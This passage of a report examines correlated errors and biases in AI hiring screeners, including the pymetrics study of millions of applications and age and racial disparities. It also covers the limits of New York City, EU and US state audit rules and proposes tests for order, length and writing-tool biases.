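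Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and rated 450 of the combinations themselves. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. This is probably somewhat too high, because a mistake in the human rating makes both models look wrong in the same direction.

They then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, though some of these may have been unsuitable for the job.

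Other tasks show the same tendency:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.
- The judges in the cover-letter experiment largely agreed on which tools' letters they liked, and all 18 models in the essay study undermarked long essays relative to short ones.

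Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39:

```
independent votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2
```

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would provide only about 2.6 independent votes. Across three sets of questions, the nine models provided 2.2 to 2.5. Human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8, so their errors overlapped too, but less.

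Models often disagree about individual applicants. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) reports that three models reached different final judgements on 39% of résumés. Models can disagree this often and still share many errors. If three judges each wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, they will split on about 38% of those applicants.

### Older applicants

Shared errors are especially concerning when they fall on one group. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten open-weight models choose between two invented applicants for the same job, in 76 occupations. They varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest race, gender and age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant more than half the time. If each model's preference were decided by a coin toss,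 about 1% of applicants would be excluded.

They tested each model before and after post-training, and exclusion rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of that rise may be legitimate, since the post-trained models gave more weight to skills and experience, and every model should reject the weaker of two applicants.

The difference by age is harder to justify. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of applicants whose graduation dates suggested they were over 45, compared with 14.5% of those who seemed to be under 35, though their profiles were otherwise identical. Post-training made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. These were fairly small models reading short, structured profiles, so the size of the gap may differ for large commercial models.

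### Four million real applications

The best evidence from actual hiring concerns pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games rather than a language model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company could not veto the findings.

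Applicants play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in pymetrics' database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications did not get a recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because employers with thousands of applicants seldom consider those who aren't recommended, but the researchers didn't observe the employers' final decisions.

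Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently turned down 41.8% of applicants, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough, because some positions were much more selective than others. Bommasani and colleagues allowed for this by asking how often different, randomly chosen applicants to the same positions would all have been rejected. Real applicants were rejected from every position significantly more often than that.

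The 4% represents only about 21 people, because 522 people applied to exactly ten positions. The evidence for repeated rejection is much stronger for people who applied to fewer positions, because that sample is far larger.

Employers rarely used the same model. A more common cause was probably that pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days. An applicant who played badly one evening because they were tired could have that result used in every application for most of a year.

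To see whether applying more widely would help, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also sampled only from positions that shared applicants with those a person had actually applied to. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

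### Were the employers' own decisions more independent?

Bommasani and colleagues ran the same analysis on the 83,000 invented applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to large American companies. Repeated rejection occurred about as often as it would if the companies had made their decisions independently. The researchers suggest that excess repeated rejection may therefore be a distinctive feature of centralised screening.

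Differences between the two groups of applicants weaken that comparison. Kline and colleagues designed their applicants to be about equally appealing, so employers had few differences in quality to agree on. The people who played the pymetrics games differed in ability, and independent recruiters might also have all rejected the weakest of them. The pymetrics study didn't separately measure how good the applicants were, so it can't show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

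### Why a pooled audit missed the racial gaps

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Under a common American guideline, a hiring process deserves scrutiny if a group's ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled the applications to all positions and found no such gap. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled their data. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants, which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.90.

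The picture changed when they analysed each position separately, as the guideline intends.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that fail the test | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's members who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most-selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

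Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains how pooling hides such gaps. Its example is a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool recommends 80% of Black and 60% of White applicants for the warehouse, and 30% and 50% for finance. If half of each group applies for each job, the pooled rate is 55% for both groups, even though the impact ratio for Black applicants in finance is 0.6.

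These gaps don't prove illegal discrimination, because an employer may be able to show that a test predicts job performance. They may also give an incomplete picture, since about 60% of applicants didn't report their race. But the gaps appeared even though the games contain no names or other obvious signs of race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model, so neither precaution guarantees equal results.

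### What carries over to language models

The lesson about pooling applies to vendors of any kind of software. The study also shows that related but different models can reject the same people more often than they would by chance.

The rates don't transfer to language models. Each pymetrics model learned from one client's staff, whereas many employers may use the same chatbot with similar prompts, which could make language models' decisions more uniform. On the other hand, an applicant can rewrite a résumé for each job but can't replay the pymetrics games. Some language models also score the same résumé differently from one run to the next. This is a fault for employers, but it gives a wrongly rejected applicant some chance of passing at the next company.

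### Is a shared evaluator worse than many human ones?

People share prejudices too. Interviewers in many studies favoured standard accents, so an applicant with a strong accent can't escape the problem by changing employers. But people seem to share their errors less than models do, judging by Kohli's annotators and the human forecasters. Racial discrimination also varied widely between companies in the experiment by Kline and colleagues.

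Hedden and Raghavan (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will not get one, however the employers choose. The 30% in the five-employer example depends on each employer having a fixed pass mark and leaving jobs empty if too few people reach it. In a market with a fixed number of jobs, someone else gets the job that the rejected applicant should have had. This is a good answer to the fear that monoculture causes unemployment, but it is less reassuring if the same people always lose out.

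They also argue that a shared bias is easier to find and correct, because the results depend on one ranking instead of many separate decisions. One repair could then help applicants at every employer. But someone has to run the right test. The pymetrics records contained evidence of the racial gaps for years, but the company's pooled analysis didn't reveal them.

A better evaluator could make up for some of the harm. In the hiring simulations by Kim and colleagues, firms hired the best people when they used the newest models, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. Suppose five employers share a model that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30%. The average number of wrong rejections per qualified applicant would fall from 1.5 to 0.5. But all five employers would still reject the same 10% of qualified applicants, about 40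 times as many as would be rejected everywhere if five independent recruiters each wrongly rejected 30%.

Firms can also use different models and prompts, but switching models appears to help only modestly. In one of the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the correlation of errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different ones. In the five-employer example, that difference would lower the rate of rejection by all five from 11% to 8% in the all-or-nothing version, and from 6% to 4% with uneven risk. Changing the prompt may not help much either, since Kohli found a similarly low number of independent votes with each of three prompts.

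Hedden and Raghavan describe another option, proposed by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, in which firms randomise part of their screening. If each of the five employers let through a random 20% of the people the shared model rejected, the share of qualified applicants rejected by all five would drop from 30% to 0.3 × 0.8⁵, or about 10%. The employers would also have to look at more unsuitable applicants, so they might randomise only among people just below the cut-off, where the model's decisions are least reliable.

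## What audits of hiring systems test and what they miss

New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get a bias audit every year. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. It doesn't test whether the result changes with the order, length or style of applications, or with the AI tool an applicant used. The main duties in the EU's AI Act and in two state laws don't mention such tests either. An auditor could run these tests with methods that researchers already use, but would need help from the employer and the software's vendor.

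### New York City's audit

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants or employees up for promotion. According to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. Auditors aren't independent if they helped develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the vendor or for an employer that uses it, or have a financial interest in either.

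The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. It doesn't have to cover age or disability. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio. In the rule's own example, a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants:

```
White selection rate:  412 / 797 = 51.7%
Black selection rate:  170 / 390 = 43.6%
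impact ratio for Black applicants:  43.6 / 51.7 = 0.84
```

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

The law sets no minimum ratio. In another of the rule's examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The audit rule wouldn't stop the employer from using that tool, though the employer might be breaking anti-discrimination law. That ratio is unreliable, because it is based on only 12 women, three of whom scored above the median.

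### A perfect ratio that hides a bias

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and half of each group wrote their applications with the same model the employer uses to judge them.

| | Used the employer's model | Did not use it | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 150 of 500 (30%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Group B selected | 150 of 500 (30%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

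The tool selects 20% of each group, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the auditor instead compared applicants by the writing tool they used, the selection rates would be 10% and 30%, for a ratio of 0.33. That would be a good reason to investigate, though it wouldn't prove bias, since the people who used the model might also be better qualified.

The city's audit would show a disparity only if the two groups used the model at different rates. If 75% of group A and 25% of group B used it, the tool would select 25% of A and 15% of B, for a ratio of 0.6. The employer might then look for racial bias, even though the difference came from how the judge scored the writing.

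Using the median can also hide a gap. Suppose half the men and half the women score above it, but the employer interviews only the top tenth, which includes 15% of the men and 5% of the women. The published ratio would be 1.0, but the ratio for interviews would be 0.33.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. These covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

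Many of these audits reveal little about the employer that published them. The rule lets an auditor pool data from several employers, and pooling can hide gaps, as it did at pymetrics. For 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't tell which job the tool was for. If there isn't enough real data, an auditor may use test data instead. Some auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so those scores contain no information about the tool.

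About half of the audits (53%) reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the usual American guideline. But 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, so the true ratios could be higher or lower. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far off a group's selection rate could be if all the unknown applicants belonged to that group:

```
lowest possible rate  = selected / (applicants + unknown)
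highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)
```

For example, suppose a tool selects 40 of a group's 100 applicants and 50% of the most-selected group, and another 50 applicants didn't state their race. The reported ratio is 0.8, but the true one could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2, depending on how many of those 50 belong to the first group and how many of them were selected. By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers concede that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

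Employers can also avoid the audit. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. An employer that gives equal weight to a model's score and a recruiter's rating could conclude that it is exempt. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that the law essentially leaves this judgement to the companies.

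New York City may soon enforce its AI hiring law more strictly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects the city's consumer and worker protection agency to become more aggressive, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement would probably lead to more audits, but they would still test only for gaps by sex and race.

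### The EU's AI Act

The EU's rules for "high-risk" systems cover hiring more broadly. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of official examples, lists software that ranks CVs or scores applicants' answers as high-risk, even when recruiters can overrule it. The rules don't cover software that helps applicants tailor their CVs, although the unfair advantage may come from the combination of that software and the system that judges the CVs.

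Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties don't apply to hiring systems until 2 December 2027. The Act will cover a system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. A new language model can have different biases, so it may matter a lot whether replacing the model inside a screening tool counts as a significant change.

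Article 10 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires an examination of the system's data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. This duty falls on the developer. Employers must follow the developer's instructions, provide competent human oversight, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months and inform the people it affects, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

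Neither article mentions order, length, style or writing tools. Some style biases might still count as prohibited discrimination, such as a penalty for a dialect spoken mostly by one ethnic group. A preference for the first CV in a list normally wouldn't, unless the list's order is related to ethnicity, as alphabetical order by surname can be.

The original Act let developers process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and with safeguards. The 2026 regulation also extends this permission to employers. That could help fill in the data that Gerchick and colleagues found missing in New York, if applicants are willing to provide it.

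### State laws

An Illinois law in force since 1 January 2026 requires employers to give notice when they use AI and bans discriminatory uses in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A ban alone doesn't give employers a way to test for discrimination, and a language model that favours padded or AI-written letters may not be discriminating against any group the law protects.

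Colorado's new AI law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Employers will have to notify applicants, offer a process for human review of adverse decisions and keep records for three years (Argento, Gordon and Wang, *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law*). The law it replaces would also have required impact assessments and annual reviews (Proskauer, *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*). Enforcement may start late. LawFuel reports that a court has suspended it while a case involving the AI company xAI continues.

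### An audit that would find these biases

An auditor could look for the biases these laws don't mention by running 200 real applications for a past vacancy through the employer's whole system, including any similarity search, with the same prompt and cut-off. The auditor would first run the unchanged applications seven times to measure noise, as Ul Haq and colleagues did, and then change one thing at a time.

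| Test | What the auditor changes | What a sound system does |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Shuffles the applications and, separately, their labels, or swaps the two in a pair | Chooses the same people |
| Length | Adds words but no facts in one version, and cuts words but no facts in another | Gives the same score |
| Writing tool | Starts from human-written text and has the judge's own model and a rival's each rewrite it | Gives the same score, unless the job involves writing |
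| Register | Words the same answer confidently in one version and cautiously in another | Gives the same score, unless the manner matters for the job |
| Control | Removes a required qualification | Gives a lower score |

Apart from the order test, this makes eight versions of each application, including the original. Scoring each version seven times takes 200 × 8 × 7 = 11,200 requests, which would cost a few hundred dollars at the few cents per score that Yang and colleagues paid. Checking the rewrites would probably cost more, because someone has to confirm that each version contains the same facts. If the auditor adds versions in a dialect or in a language learner's English, people who speak or teach that variety should check them.

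### From scores to shortlists

The auditor should also measure changes to the shortlist. Suppose the employer interviews 20 of the 200 applicants. The auditor picks 100 of them at random, gives the system the AI-rewritten versions of their applications and leaves the other 100 as they were. If the judge has no preference, each half should get about ten of the places. If the rewritten half gets 14, the city's formula gives:

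```
rewritten applications:  14 / 100 = 14%
original applications:    6 / 100 =  6%
impact ratio:             6 / 14  = 0.43
```

This ratio is easier to interpret than one for race or sex because the auditor chose at random whose applications to rewrite, so the two halves are equally well qualified on average.

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten, so the auditor should repeat the test with many random halves and average the results. If the system scores applications one at a time, the auditor can do this without extra requests by recombining the two scores already collected for each applicant. A system that compares or ranks applicants would need new requests for each split.

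The employer should decide what it will tolerate before seeing the results. With 20 places, a limit of 0.8 on the ratio would allow an average split of about 11 to 9. The employer also needs a limit on how many people gain or lose a place, because rewriting may help some applicants and harm others while the ratio stays at 1.0. The auditor should first subtract the changes that occur when the system reruns the unchanged applications. Pagan and colleagues made a similar correction to the displacement rate they used for cover letters.

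The auditor should repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model or the employer changes the prompt, because the old results may no longer apply. New York's rule requires a new audit after a year, but not after an update. Gerchick and colleagues found it hard to compare one year's audit with the next because the audits didn't give version numbers. Reusing the same applications would make the comparison easy, as long as the vendor doesn't see them and adjust the model to pass.

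### Practical obstacles

Employers usually can't see which tool an applicant used. They could ask, but applicants may not answer honestly if they think the answer will count against them. Detection software misses some AI-written text, which makes a gap in selection rates look smaller. In the example with selection rates of 30% and 10%, suppose the software recognises only half of the applications written with the employer's model. The other half are then counted with the unflagged applications, which raises that group's selection rate from 10% to about 17% and the ratio from 0.33 to 0.56. An auditor who produces the rewrites avoids this problem, but still needs originals that people wrote themselves. Those may have to come from volunteers or from before chatbots were common.

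Access is another difficulty. Local Law 144 doesn't specify what access an auditor must get, and Gerchick and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors described serious trouble obtaining data. To run the tests above, an auditor must be able to submit thousands of altered applications to the version the employer uses and see the scores as well as the final shortlist, but doesn't need the model's internals. An employer is most likely to get this access if it asks before signing the contract. Gerchick and colleagues also suggest that lawmakers consider giving auditors a way to run any test they like without seeing the vendor's secrets.

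Invented CVs are easier to obtain than real ones, but if they are closely matched, they can exaggerate how many decisions a bias would change in a real pool. Real applications avoid this problem but contain personal information, so the employer would need a lawful way to share them. The experiments could only supplement the city's audit, because an employer with enough data from its own use of a tool isn't allowed to rely on test data for that audit.

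Human review doesn't solve the problem if recruiters read only the applications that the model has passed, because they may notice a weak applicant on the shortlist but not a good one the model rejected. Colorado's review process could help because it starts with people who have been turned down. But a reviewer who sees only one application can't tell whether the model would have passed it if the same facts had been worded differently.

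An employer could also have recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the scores. If 5% of the rejected applicants deserved an interview, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The recruiters would still have to recognise the mistake, and they may share some of the model's biases.

A thorough audit can create evidence against the employer that pays for it. Consumer Reports quotes researchers who warn that lawyers may consider it less risky to ignore Local Law 144 than to publish signs of discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws make employers register an audit with the regulator before they use a tool, with clear penalties if they don't.
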